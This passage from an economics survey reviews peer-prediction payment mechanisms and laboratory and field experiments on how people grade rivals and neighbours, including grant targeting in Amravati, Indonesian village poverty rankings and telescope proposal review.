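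A mechanism can compare some reports with those of a trusted reader, such as a teaching assistant, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues show that, for all the peer-prediction mechanisms they examined, this works better than making peer-prediction payments for the unchecked reports.

To see why, suppose the principal multiplies Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments by 500, reading costs a reviewer 20, and the trusted reader is also right 80 per cent of the time. When checked, an honest reviewer earns 90 on average before the cost of reading, while one who judges by title earns 0. If unchecked reports earn fixed pay, the principal needs to check only 20/90, or 22 per cent, of the reports. If peer prediction sets the pay for unchecked reports, reviewers who all judge by title earn 250 for each unchecked report, while honest reviewers earn 90 − 20 = 70 for every report, checked or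 not. Honesty then pays more only if the principal checks at least 72 per cent.

Larger payments widen the gap. If the principal multiplies payments by 5,000, checks alone need to cover 2.2 per cent of reports, while the combined scheme still needs about 65 per cent. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the necessary scale. That objection is fair if the principal pays in money and has little of it, but Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the principal nothing, as with course marks or points on a website. Checks also require a trusted reader who can judge quality, and no such reader exists for questions of personal taste.

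Shnayder and colleagues reply that cues do no harm if the intended judgement produces more correlation than any cue. But reviewers tend to agree more about typos than about the quality of an argument.

Kong and Schoenebeck reply more constructively, proposing to pay only for what a report reveals beyond the cues that are easy to notice. They assume that a careful reader also notices what a careless reader would. In their example, evaluators can look at an essay's length, writing and quality. They all see the length correctly, but their judgements are right 90 per cent of the time about writing and 70 per cent about quality. If an evaluator considers only length and writing, their report provides 0.919 units of information about another evaluator's judgements. Assessing quality as well raises this to just 0.931, so paying for total information gives evaluators almost no reason to assess quality.

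The difference is clearer if the principal considers only essays with the same length and writing. Among these, an evaluator who has read for quality provides 0.0115 units of information about another's judgement of quality, compared with 0.0041 for one who has not. Kong and Schoenebeck give this information a weight of about 424, compared with 0.56 for information about writing, and show that reading for quality becomes worthwhile for the two evaluators who find it easiest. The principal must know which cues take little effort to judge, or ask enough questions to find out. If reviewers secretly agree to judge by titles, and nobody reports the titles as a cue, the principal cannot correct for them.

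### Luck and merit

A payment that is right on average can be badly wrong in an individual case, and the determinant score is an extreme example. With four proposals, two honest reviewers who are 80 per cent accurate earn 0 about 92 per cent of the time, 1 about 6 per cent of the time and −1 about 2 per cent of the time. To compensate them for reading four proposals at a cost of 20 each, the principal would have to multiply these payments by almost 2,500.

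Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is less erratic but still depends heavily on luck. Over ten separate comparisons with honest peers, a reviewer who guesses does at least as well as one with 80 per cent accuracy about a third of the time. Over 40 comparisons, this happens about one time in seven.

Burrell and Schoenebeck use the term *measurement integrity* for how reliably payments reflect the quality of individual reports. They point out that an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F is not the same as a B. They tested measurement integrity for students who earn marks for grading one another's work. In their simulated class, students differed in bias and effort, and each graded four submissions per assignment from 0 to 10. They also used about 10,900 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

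Most of the published mechanisms measured quality worse than simple baselines, such as paying students according to how close the grades they give come to the average. But the mechanisms that measured quality best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Some mechanisms measured quality better and became less vulnerable when Burrell and Schoenebeck added a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability.

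The real data may favour the baseline, because some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that used the peer grades. The simulations do not have this problem and gave the same main results.

Unless Burrell and Schoenebeck changed the setting substantially, the determinant score gave every student 0 because pairs of students had graded too few of the same submissions. With 11 possible grades, Kong's method needs two students to grade the same 22 submissions. A student who grades four submissions for each of ten assignments grades only 40, and shares few of them with any one classmate. Kong proves that better graders earn more on average if at least three graders are informative, but this average is over many courses, and a better grader may not earn more in a single course.

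Luck can also change incentives. Suppose an instructor gives credit to any grader who scores at least 0 on a single comparison under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Honest graders pass 84 per cent of the time, but if everyone always says "good", everyone passes. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stricter kind of truthfulness, under which honesty gives the best chance of passing, whatever the pass mark. One way to achieve it, which goes back to Miller and colleagues, is to use the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. Everyone then wants to maximise their average score, but the lottery makes each person's reward even more random.

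### When the questions are people

All of these methods assume that the questions look alike before anyone studies them, but candidates for a grant or for village aid often don't. Suppose half of the applicants come from famous universities, where 90 per cent of proposals are good, and the rest from places where 10 per cent are. If reviewers report only the university's reputation, they always agree about the same applicant and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.50, the same as if they had gone by titles.

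The principal can remove this advantage by measuring blind agreement separately within each group. Agents who report by reputation then earn nothing, but agents who judge honestly earn only 0.065, because most applicants within a group are of the same quality. In a small village, the households may differ so visibly that no two are comparable enough to group together.

Pairs of judges may also have too few candidates in common. If 1,000 applicants each review ten random proposals, two reviewers of the same proposal will usually share no others. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule still works, since it needs only one shared proposal and others that the two do not share. The determinant score needs four shared proposals for a yes-or-no question and ten for a five-point scale. The principal could put applicants into groups of 12 who all judge one another, so that any two of them share ten proposals, but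 members of a small group can more easily make deals. In a village, the principal cannot control which other households each household knows.

Rankings and quotas also violate the methods' requirement that reports on different candidates be independent. A judge who must name exactly two deserving candidates out of ten cannot name a third, so the judge's report on one candidate depends on the reports on the others.

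If the judges are rivals, the payments must again outweigh what a judge could expect to gain by lying to win the prize. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a false report lowers the average payment by 0.36 before scaling, so in the earlier example of a grant worth 1,000, the principal must multiply the payments by at least 278. This is about the same as the payment for a match under the single-question method, so when payments cannot be negative, asking more questions does not make it cheaper to keep rivals honest.

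Asking more questions helps with one problem from the previous section, where a reviewer who expected a rival to call every proposal bad earned the most by doing the same. Here, a report of "bad" gains 1 for matching the rival on the same proposal and loses 1 for matching on a different one, so it earns nothing overall. A report of "good" also earns nothing. Because the two reports pay the same, the reviewer has no financial reason to copy the rival or to be honest, and the report depends on the reviewer's own interest in the grant.

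## Laboratory experiments on peer evaluation

In a laboratory, an experimenter can assess everyone's work independently and measure how inaccurate rivals' reports are. If participants care only about money and grade one another for a prize, each should give every rival the lowest possible grade. Very few do, though many bias their grades in their own favour.

### Marking rivals down

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had 224 students prepare letters for posting and judge one another's output. The figures below come from an earlier version with 160 students (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007).

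Eight students at a time spent 30 minutes printing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each person's box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. A student's adjusted output was the count multiplied by the quality rating, and each adjusted envelope earned $1. A US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the outcome later counted and rated all the envelopes.

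Some students earned only this piece rate. Others competed in a tournament, in which the student with the highest adjusted output also won $25. In one version of the tournament, only the experimenter's assessment counted. In the other, the principal averaged the assessments of the experimenter and the seven rivals.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes produced | Adjusted output, letter carrier's assessment | Adjusted output, other students' assessment |
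|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, only the experimenter judges | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals judge too | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When rivals helped decide who won the bonus, they credited each other with two fewer adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did. In the tournament where their assessments did not count, the gap was nearly half as large and only marginally significant. Competition may therefore make people judge each other more harshly even when they have nothing to gain by it.

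Students could lie about the number of envelopes or about their quality, and they preferred to lie about quality, where lies are harder to expose. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that, in the tournament where rivals judged each other's work, a student rated an equally productive rival's quality about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did. For a rival with 12 envelopes, this lowers adjusted output by 2.3. Students systematically undercounted only when a rival had produced more than they had, and when the rival was four envelopes ahead, they reported a lead of about three. In 22 of roughly 280 assessments, a student credited a rival with fewer than five envelopes, and in nine of those 22, with none.

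Students also produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes when rivals could judge them. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall in adjusted output to the fear of unfair reports. Only 60 per cent of students in this tournament expected others to report their output correctly, compared with 88 per cent across the whole experiment, and the fall disappears once the analysis accounts for these expectations. But students stated their expectations at the end of the session, so some may have expected poor reports because they knew they had done poor work.

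The experiment measures the harm from asking rivals to evaluate each other but not the benefit, because the experimenter could judge an envelope as well as the students could. A principal who needs information from peers might accept some sabotage to get it.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, varied the prize to change the incentive to lie. Their 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, they graded three other pictures from 0 to 10, and pictures with high grades went on display. In one condition, each displayed picture earned its creator a fixed amount of money, and in the other, the successful artists shared the reward.

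With a fixed reward and no limit on the number of winners, a reviewer gains nothing by keeping another picture out, so the rule is impartial. Olckers and Walsh report that under this rule participants graded direct competitors much like everyone else. When artists shared the reward, they gave direct competitors lower grades, and reviewers agreed with one another less.

In an article for The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, one of the experimenters writes that 620 outside raters then judged the pictures. The exhibitions rejected more good pictures under competition and accepted more weak ones without it. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative. Removing the incentive to lie therefore had drawbacks, and a funder with a fixed number of grants could not let the number of winners vary so freely.

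### Why people lie less than they could

Görlitz and Sels (2025), in *Gender Differences in Performance Evaluations*, report an experiment in Gothenburg in which 140 students competed in groups of five for a prize of 500 kronor (about $50). Each student had three minutes to list unusual uses for a sheet of paper. Each student then graded all five lists in their group, including their own, from 0 to 10, and the highest total won. A student who cared only about winning would give themselves ten and everyone else zero. If all five did this, they would tie at ten points and the grades would not show who deserved to win. Only eight of the 140 students graded this way.

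Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, explain such restraint by assuming that winners dislike being suspected of cheating. Players in their model know how good each entry is but see only who won, so they become suspicious when a weak entry wins. In the equilibrium they construct, the probability that a player cheats, multiplied by the amount of cheating needed, is the same for everyone. If one player has to exaggerate by 10 points and another by 20, the first cheats twice as often. Better players therefore win more often, although nobody is always honest.

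They tested the model in a contest with the same task and found that each step up an objective ranking of the entries raised a player's chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points. If every step has the same effect, the best of five players wins about 39 per cent of the time and the worst about 1 per cent, whereas a lottery would give each 20 per cent. Asking rivals was therefore better than drawing lots, even with no safeguard.

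The prospect of exposure may also discourage people from favouring themselves when they grade. Görlitz and Sels told half of their students that everyone would see an objective creativity score for each player at the end, although this score would not affect the prize. Without this announcement, men graded themselves 4.6 points higher than their rivals on average, and women 2.2 points higher. With it, the gaps were 2.4 points for men and 2.7 for women. The evidence that the announcement changed men's behaviour more than women's is fragile, because the difference loses statistical significance when the analysis controls for how justifiable students consider cheating. However, the announcement may itself have influenced their answers about cheating.

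Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that participants harmed their rivals less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", and more when the gap between the prizes was larger.

That last result suggests that a research grant would tempt people more than a prize of $25 or $50. But the students in Gothenburg competed anonymously, whereas colleagues and neighbours have reputations to protect. They also have friends to help and favours to return, motives that are largely absent among strangers in a laboratory. Some of these differences would encourage lying and others would discourage it, so the size of an effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a real allocation. The experiments are better evidence that people respond to an incentive to lie, and that they prefer lies they can pass off as matters of opinion.

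Participants also had the work they were judging in front of them, so an experiment of this kind cannot show whether villagers know enough about each other's poverty to be worth asking.

Contest rules can also intensify rivalry. In an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues, 200 students each graded three peers. According to Görlitz and Sels, the experiment found that raters in mixed groups were more likely to understate their competitors' performance when a gender quota determined the winner. One possible reason is that candidates for a reserved place compete only with one another, so each has fewer rivals to beat.

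### How well people manipulate

Giving every rival the lowest grade takes no skill, but manipulating a ranking is harder because somebody has to come first. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) instructed 55 students from a graduate course on AI to manipulate rankings. The experiment therefore measures skill at lying and does not measure how many people would choose to lie.

Each student played one of 20 contestants, who had values from 1 to 20. The student saw their own value and those of four others, and ranked the four. The contestants' positions in these rankings determined the final order. In the first four rounds, the other contestants were computer players that ranked honestly. After each of these rounds, students learned whether their strategy was better on average than a random ranking.

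The two most common strategies were to reverse the honest order and to rank the others by how far their values were from the student's own, furthest first. For example, a student with a value of 10 who is ranking others worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 would report the order 2, 7, 12, 16 under the first strategy and 2, 16, 7, 12 under the second.

| Strategy | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
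| Honesty | 16 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Reversal | 2 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| Distance | 2 | 16 | 7 | 12 |

Reversal is no better than honesty when averaged over all possible values. It can help strong contestants by pushing down others near the top, but it can hurt weak ones by giving the best places to those just below them. Ranking by distance helps contestants of every value because it puts their closest rivals last and gives the top places to contestants who are out of reach or far behind.

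In the first round, half of the students whose strategies the researchers could classify used reversal and 37 per cent used distance. The researchers gave a hint about the rules after the second round, and by the fourth round 96 per cent used distance.

In the fifth round, students played against one another. Most still ranked by distance, but 16 per cent of those classified took into account that others would do the same. If everyone ranks distant contestants first, the best and the worst both do well because they are far from most of the others, so a contestant worth 19 should treat one worth 2 as a close rival.

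Olckers and Walsh suggest that a principal might exploit the difficulty of manipulation, since agents who cannot work out the best lie may prefer to tell the truth. These students soon learned to manipulate, but they knew their own value exactly and received feedback after every attempt. A grant applicant who competes once a year has neither advantage. But clumsy lies can still distort the result without helping the liar, as reversal did.

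### Catching manipulators

Stelmakh and colleagues also used the experiment to try out a statistical test for manipulation. The test measures how much each agent's ranking helps that agent's own entry, then repeats the calculation many times, randomly reassigning the entries to agents each time. If the rankings help more under the real assignment than under nearly all the random ones, at least one agent has probably manipulated their ranking.

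Stelmakh and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time. When it could use honest rankings for comparison, such as an instructor's, it detected manipulation in 57 to 100 per cent of trials in each of the first four rounds. Without them, it detected manipulation in at most 17 per cent. In the fifth round it detected little either way, which they attribute to an unlucky assignment of contestants to reviewers. The test assesses the group as a whole, so a principal can use it to detect manipulation but not to identify whom to punish.

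An instructor can check individual graders by hiding audited papers, which the instructor has already graded, among the papers they mark. Chakraborty and colleagues studied this approach in a classroom with 69 students, each of whom graded five peers. If one in every five papers is audited, a fifth of the students' marking adds nothing to the class's grades.

Agents can also help a principal decide whom to investigate. Bao and colleagues ran an experiment with 300 students in which suspects in a simulated crime could nominate another suspect. Olckers and Walsh report that this can reduce overall crime.

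### Impartial rules and effort

*Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* (Grieder and Schuhmacher, 2025) compares an impartial rule with three alternatives. Business school students formed groups of one manager and three employees for eight rounds. The employees chose how much costly effort to contribute, and their total contribution determined the size of a bonus pool. The employees saw each employee's contribution, but the manager saw only the total.

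Each employee then proposed a division of the pool. In some groups, employees could give themselves a share, and in others they had to divide the whole pool between the other two. The average of the proposals determined the bonuses in some groups, while in others the manager set them after seeing the proposals.

When employees must leave themselves out of their proposals and the average proposal sets the bonuses, no employee's proposal affects their own bonus in that round. This impartial rule led to more effort than any of the other three. When the manager had the final say, requiring employees to leave themselves out still made their proposals less distorted but did not increase effort. Managers tended to give low contributors more, and high contributors less, than the average proposal implied. The principal's commitment to use the reports as promised mattered as much as how it collected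 them.

Under the impartial rule, an employee who does all the work can receive at most two thirds of the pool, because that employee's own proposal still gives a third to the other two. The groups also stayed together for eight rounds, so employees could return favours in later rounds, which impartiality within a single round does not prevent.

Impartial rules may be less effective when judging takes effort. Kotturi and colleagues' *HirePeer* studied impartial selection for freelance jobs with 320 online workers, who compared applications two at a time. Stelmakh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that impartial rules make reviewers try less hard. This is consistent with the bonus experiment, where a fair bonus gave employees more reason to work and could not make them review less carefully, because they saw one another's contributions without having to investigate.

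### Paying for honesty

Payments could motivate reviewers to try harder, but only if they respond as the theory assumes. *Trick or Treat* tested peer prediction with human players, who often settled on uninformative reports. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest that people in such experiments may fail to tell the truth partly because honesty is only one of several equilibria.

Tests of the Bayesian truth serum look more encouraging, but most of those Lehmann reviewed simply told participants that they would earn more by being honest. These tests do not show whether people would stay honest after seeing how the payments work. Stelmakh's students abandoned a strategy that did not benefit them after only a few rounds of feedback. A stricter test of the serum would have the same people answer repeatedly and show them their earnings each time, so that anyone who could earn more by lying would have a chance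 to discover it.

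## Field experiments on aid and business grants

A lender or aid agency that asks people to judge their neighbours relies on what those people already know, which may be very little. Researchers have tested this knowledge in India, Indonesia and Côte d'Ivoire, and the results depend on which questions the researchers asked and how well the neighbours knew one another.

### Predicting who would profit from a grant

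The most thorough test took place in Amravati, an Indian city of about 550,000 people. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, recruited 1,345 people who ran very small businesses, such as tailors, hairdressers and grocers. They put neighbours together in 274 groups, most with five members. Everyone ranked their group by how much each person's monthly profits would rise after a grant of $100 (about 6,000 rupees). This is harder than ranking people by what they earn now, since the owner of a thriving shop may have no use for more stock. Respondents also said which fifth of the wider community each person belonged in, so that the researchers could compare people across groups.

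About a third of the entrepreneurs then received grants by lottery. Because selection was random, Hussam and colleagues could estimate the return to a grant at each level of the peer rankings by comparing winners with losers.

| Position in the peer rankings | Monthly return, measured by household income | Monthly return, measured by business profits |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| Middle third | 0.1% | 4.5% |
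| Bottom third | −7.5% | 2.5% |
| Everyone | 9.4% | 11.4% |

The estimates for the bottom third are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and those for the middle third are not significantly higher. Giving all grants to the top third would have roughly tripled the return measured by income and doubled it measured by profits. Peer value therefore varied a great deal in Amravati, so a principal who wanted to raise earnings had good reason to ask for peer reports.

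The grant led entrepreneurs in the top third to work about six more hours a week, and this extra labour accounts for part of their return. After subtracting its value, their return was still about 23 per cent a month. The top third also started with profits about 50 per cent higher than those of the bottom third, so a programme that selected people this way would raise earnings but would tend to pass over the poorest.

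Adding the entrepreneurs' self-rankings did not significantly improve the predictions, so a principal would have lost little accuracy by leaving them out, as DIC requires.

### Neighbours or a survey

Hussam and colleagues found that the peer rankings contain information about returns that a lender could not get from data on each applicant's education, income and business. Among entrepreneurs with the same observable traits, those in the top third of the rankings earned monthly returns 18 to 36 percentage points higher than those in the bottom third.

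It is less clear whether neighbours could replace a survey. The published article reported that peer rankings and observable traits were about equally informative. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main results but found a coding error in this comparison. In their correction, Hussam and colleagues conclude that observable traits are the better guide if a principal can use only one source. The third of entrepreneurs with the most promising traits earned 25.8 per cent a month in extra profits, compared with 24.2 per cent for the third whom peers ranked highest. The gap was larger for income, at about 40 per cent compared with 30.

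Combining the two sources raised the return to 37.8 per cent measured by profits and to about 47 per cent measured by income, but the improvement in the income measure over traits alone is not statistically significant.

This comparison favours the survey, however, because the researchers fitted their statistical model to the results of the same grants they used to judge it, while the neighbours made their predictions before anyone had received a grant. The researchers' method limits the resulting bias, but a lender that has never given out grants at random would have no such results to fit a model to.

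### When a ranking could help win the grant

The entrepreneurs ranked one another's returns before learning that their answers could affect the lottery. Hussam and colleagues then told half of the groups that, for the next few questions, the person the group ranked highest would receive extra lottery tickets. These questions concerned household income, assets and business profits, and the researchers compared the answers with each household's own answers to an earlier survey.

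The measure of accuracy is how much a household's position in the survey data rises with its position in the peer rankings. With nothing at stake, a household that was ten percentiles higher in the average peer ranking was 2.4 percentiles higher in the survey data. When tickets were at stake, the figure was 1.7, a fall of 30 per cent that is only marginally significant. Individual reports were less accurate than averages, and their figure fell by 34 per cent, from 1.6 with nothing at stake to 1.1 with tickets at stake.

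Accuracy fell by about as much when respondents ranked their neighbours as when they assigned each one to a fifth of the community, even though people might be expected to lie less in a ranking, where they cannot place everyone at the top.

The experiment did not test whether stakes distort predictions about returns to a grant. If those predictions also lost 30 per cent of their accuracy, the top third's advantage over the average entrepreneur, measured by profits, would shrink from about 13 percentage points to 9. Asking rivals would still be much better than drawing lots, as it was in the laboratory contests.

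#### Friends and family

Respondents favoured people close to them. When they answered privately and without payment, they ranked relatives about 0.39 of a place higher than other group members on a five-place scale. They ranked close friends, as identified by the rest of the group, 0.20 of a place higher.

This favouritism was common, but the breakdown in the online appendix shows that it did not grow when the rankings began to matter. Relatives gained 0.47 of a place when nothing was at stake and 0.32 when tickets were. For close friends, the figures were 0.34 and 0.06. Something else must therefore have made the rankings less accurate.

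Respondents may have marked down rivals to improve their own chances. Hussam and colleagues suggest that some may also have tried to help poorer neighbours by ranking them higher, since the extra tickets went to whoever ranked as richest or most profitable. They could not test this directly, because any inaccurate ranking tends to place poor households too high. A principal who adopted an impartial rule would deal with rivalry but not with sympathy for the poor.

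### Payments and an audience

Hussam and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to pay respondents in some groups using a version of the robust truth serum, which scores each answer against other people's answers and predictions. Respondents predicted how others would rank each neighbour by dividing 20 coins among the possible ranks. The researchers told them that people who reported their true beliefs would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage, but did not explain the formula.

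In other groups, members sat in a circle after each question with their rankings in front of them, where everyone could see them. Some groups received both treatments and some neither. The table shows how many percentiles higher a household ranked in the survey data for each ten-percentile increase in its average peer ranking.

| How respondents reported | Nothing at stake | Tickets at stake |
|---|---|---|
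| Privately, without payment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Privately, with payment | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Publicly, without payment | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Publicly, with payment | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Payment more than doubled accuracy among people who reported privately with tickets at stake. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for peer prediction, but the estimate is imprecise and only marginally significant. When tickets were at stake, payment raised average accuracy across the private and public groups from 1.3 to 2.2, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

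Public reporting helped only when nothing was at stake. With tickets at stake, an audience may have put respondents under pressure both to be honest and to support their relatives. Most of the overall loss of accuracy occurred in the groups that reported publicly without payment. In the private, unpaid groups, which are closest to an ordinary confidential questionnaire, accuracy fell only from 1.5 to 1.2. Each cell had so few groups that chance could explain much of this pattern, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that stakes always reduce accuracy by 30 per cent.

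Payment improved private reports almost as much when nothing was at stake as when something was, so it may have worked by making people think harder. Unlike the unpaid groups, the paid groups were also told that honesty would earn them more and had to consider what their neighbours would say. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the money, the message and thinking about neighbours' answers. Respondents also had little chance to learn how the formula worked, and Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might behave differently with experience.

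The payments were small, at about 25 rupees per question for each respondent, or roughly 40 rupees for every 6,000-rupee grant for the question about returns. But the actual gain from lying was also small. The person ranked highest on a question received only one extra ticket. In a group of five with one grant, that raises the chance of winning from 20 per cent to 20.8 per cent, which is worth about 48 rupees, although respondents did not know how many tickets were at stake. If a lender gave the grant to whoever ranked highest, a lie that raised someone's chance by ten percentage points would be worth 600 rupees. The experiment does not show that modest payments could outweigh an incentive that large.

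### Poverty as villagers see it

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of choosing aid recipients in 640 Indonesian villages. The first was a *proxy means test*, a statistical formula that predicts a household's consumption from its assets. In the second, villagers ranked everyone from richest to poorest. The third combined the two.

Both methods that involved the community were somewhat worse than the formula at finding the poor, as measured by consumption per person. The difference was too small to have a significant effect on poverty under a typical programme, and villagers were more satisfied when the community did the ranking. In a later trial in about 600 villages, Alatas and colleagues again found that community targeting did worse than the formula. A third method, *self-targeting*, identified poorer recipients than the formula and cost less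 to administer.

Villagers seem to have had a different idea of poverty. In a 2010 version of the study, Alatas and colleagues reported that the community's choices matched individual villagers' rankings of one another, and their assessments of themselves, more closely than they matched spending. The usefulness of such rankings therefore depends on what the principal values. The villagers' reports are a noisy substitute for a formula if a government wants to help households with low consumption, but the reverse is true if it wants to help those whom the village considers poor.

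The villagers also agreed with one another fairly well. In *Aggregating Partial Rankings from Neighbors*, Dupas, Fafchamps and Houeix (2026) reanalysed rankings from the same 640 villages, where about nine sampled households per village ranked one another. A typical respondent could rank seven or eight of them. But a different set of respondents could have produced a noticeably different order. Even with the most precise method, the confidence interval for a household's rank covered more than a third of the possible ranks.

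#### Social distance and local leaders

Villagers can know a lot about each other, but this knowledge is unevenly spread. Bloch and Olckers describe a 2016 study by Alatas and co-authors that used social network data from the original experiment. People's knowledge of a household declined sharply with their social distance from it. Community targeting made fewer errors relative to the formula in villages with dense networks than in villages with sparse ones. A principal might therefore use network data to decide where to ask villagers and where to rely on a formula.

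Local leaders might also direct aid to their own families and supporters, which economists call *elite capture*. Alatas and co-authors concluded in 2019 that this was not a significant concern in Indonesia. Trachtman, who also worked on the experiment in Central Java, describes the Indonesian evidence as showing some capture but relatively little distortion. In Malawi, elite capture occurred but did not make targeting less accurate. In Amravati, respondents favoured their friends and relatives rather than local elites, a bias that excluding leaders from a village meeting would not reduce.

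### Where neighbours know too little

Dupas and colleagues also collected rankings in 34 poor neighbourhoods of Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, and got much less information. They asked residents to rank 14 households in neighbourhoods that often had more than 200. Of the 440 respondents, 146 ranked only one household that the researchers could identify, so their rankings could not be used to compare households' poverty. The others ranked 3.8 households on average, and nearly half of the ranked households appeared in only one person's ranking.

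The combined rankings had no statistically significant relationship with the index that the Ivorian government uses to identify the poor. In an earlier version of the study, Dupas and colleagues reported that the rankings sometimes contained cycles, such as one household ranking above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

Living close together may do little to help people in a crowded city judge each other's poverty. They may move too often to learn much about their neighbours, and Dupas and colleagues suggest that they may also hide their circumstances. Better-off households have reason to appear average so that others do not ask them for help, and poor ones may do the same to avoid stigma.

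A principal can lose some of the neighbours' information by combining their reports badly. Suppose one resident ranks six households from 1 for the poorest to 6 for the richest. Another resident knows only the two richest households, and ranks the poorer of them 1 and the other 2. If the principal averages the ranks, the second-richest household scores 3 and the third-richest scores 4, so the second-richest looks poorer although neither resident made a mistake.

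Dupas and colleagues avoid this by linking pairwise comparisons of households. If one resident says that A is poorer than B, and another says that B is poorer than C, the principal can infer that A is poorer than C. In Abidjan, the pairwise methods tracked the government's index slightly better than averaging did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the methods could not make up for what residents did not know.

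#### Temporary hardship

Even where neighbours know who is poor, their knowledge may add little to what a formula already shows. Trachtman notes in *Are our neighbors really that nosy?* that researchers often assume villagers know about one another's setbacks, such as a poor harvest or an earner's illness.

The Central Java experiment tested this assumption with measures that respond to setbacks at different speeds. According to FKP Indonesia (2022), which hosted a seminar on the study, 300 families ranked other members of their communities by consumption, neediness and assets. If neighbours notice setbacks, they should have a particular advantage on the measures that respond fastest, but Trachtman and colleagues found little evidence of this.

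This weakens the case for peer reports wherever the principal has good data on assets. Their usefulness then depends on how much peer value varies among households that look the same in the data. The Amravati rankings of returns to a grant did add information, since they predicted differences between entrepreneurs with the same observable traits. The Central Java results suggest that rankings of hardship may not, even among people who know one another well.

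### Many candidates with a few judges each

The groups in Amravati are well suited to the ranking-based mechanism. Each entrepreneur judges only four others, so informational size is at most 4/1,345, or about 0.003, if the principal scores people by the average of the community-wide ratings they receive. Suppose the principal has 448 grants, enough for a third of the entrepreneurs, and gives one to everybody who would rank in the top 448 regardless of their own reports. The principal would then award at least 444 grants without a lottery, and nobody could gain by underrating a neighbour. Hussam and colleagues did not test such a rule, but it could be used with reports collected the way they collected them.

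Separate groups would also suit the stricter version of the mechanism that guards against favouritism. A person and their friends in the group could together move only the four other members past that person, so the principal would still award at least 444 grants. However, the principal would have less information, because each entrepreneur has only four judges and two thirds of respondents had at least one relative or close friend in their group.

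Choosing jurors for their knowledge would be difficult. Hussam and colleagues asked respondents who in their group could answer each question most accurately. According to their online appendix, people named by at least three members were no more accurate than the rest.

In the Indonesian data, each villager ranked households only within their own village, so the principal cannot pool villages to make each judge's influence small. If the nine sampled households in a village competed for aid, a household that ranked all the others could change its own position relative to most of them. Few would then pass the check, and the principal would often have to keep the aid. A real programme would cover more households, but in a small village where everyone knows everyone, it may be better to have half the households judge the other half.

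In Abidjan, a typical resident can judge only a few households. This limits each resident's influence if the principal averages the reports, but a method that links pairwise comparisons can increase it. In an example from Dupas and colleagues, one observer misplaces a single household, which creates a loop in the comparisons and leaves three of five households tied, including two that the observer ranked correctly relative to each other. Their method assumes that people report honestly. If residents were competing for aid, a false comparison could change the positions of households that the liar never mentioned.

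## Peer evaluation in working institutions

Several large observatories now have applicants for telescope time judge one another's proposals. They have collected tens of thousands of these judgements, far more than any field experiment has. Employers, villages, online courses and conferences also provide records of people judging competitors or neighbours when the results had real consequences.

### Rewarding agreement with the consensus

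The observatories' systems go back to Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*. Merrifield, an astronomer, had been given three weeks to assess 113 applications to the European Southern Observatory (ESO). He and Saari, who studies the mathematics of voting, proposed sharing the work among the applicants:

1. Each applicant receives m proposals from others in the same sub-field.
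2. The applicant ranks them in the order in which the community would rank them, not by personal preference. Anyone who fails to do so drops out of the competition.
3. The observatory combines the rankings into one list.
4. Applicants whose rankings fit this list well move up it by a few places, and those whose rankings fit badly move down.

To measure the fit, the observatory adds up how far each of the m proposals is from its place in the consensus order, divides by m²/2 (rounded down), and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect match scores 1 and a reversed ranking scores 0. Merrifield and Saari suggested, for example, moving applicants up if they score above 0.6 and down if below 0.3, by up to ten places in a list of 100.

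This reward can punish a reviewer who is right when the majority is wrong. Suppose a reviewer ranks seven proposals and agrees with the consensus order, except that she knows the favourite relies on a faulty measurement. If she puts it last, it is six places from its consensus position and each of the others is one place off. She scores 1 − 12/24 = 0.5 and loses the bonus, whereas she would have scored 1 by ranking it first.

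Suppose another reviewer also agrees with the consensus, except that he moves the third-best proposal to last place because it competes with his own. He scores 1 − 8/24, or 0.67, and keeps the bonus. The reward therefore discourages an expert from reporting a serious flaw without deterring a reviewer from dishonestly ranking a single competitor last.

Merrifield and Saari recognised part of this problem. They worried that their scheme would lead to "conservative mediocrity", because reviewers would hesitate to support risky proposals. They suggested telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative proposals, so that reviewers would expect this of one another. This might correct a shared preference for caution, but it would not help the reviewer who knows about the faulty measurement, because she still expects the others to miss it. The peer-prediction rules described earlier would not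 help her either, because they also reward reports that predict what the others will say.

### Telescope time

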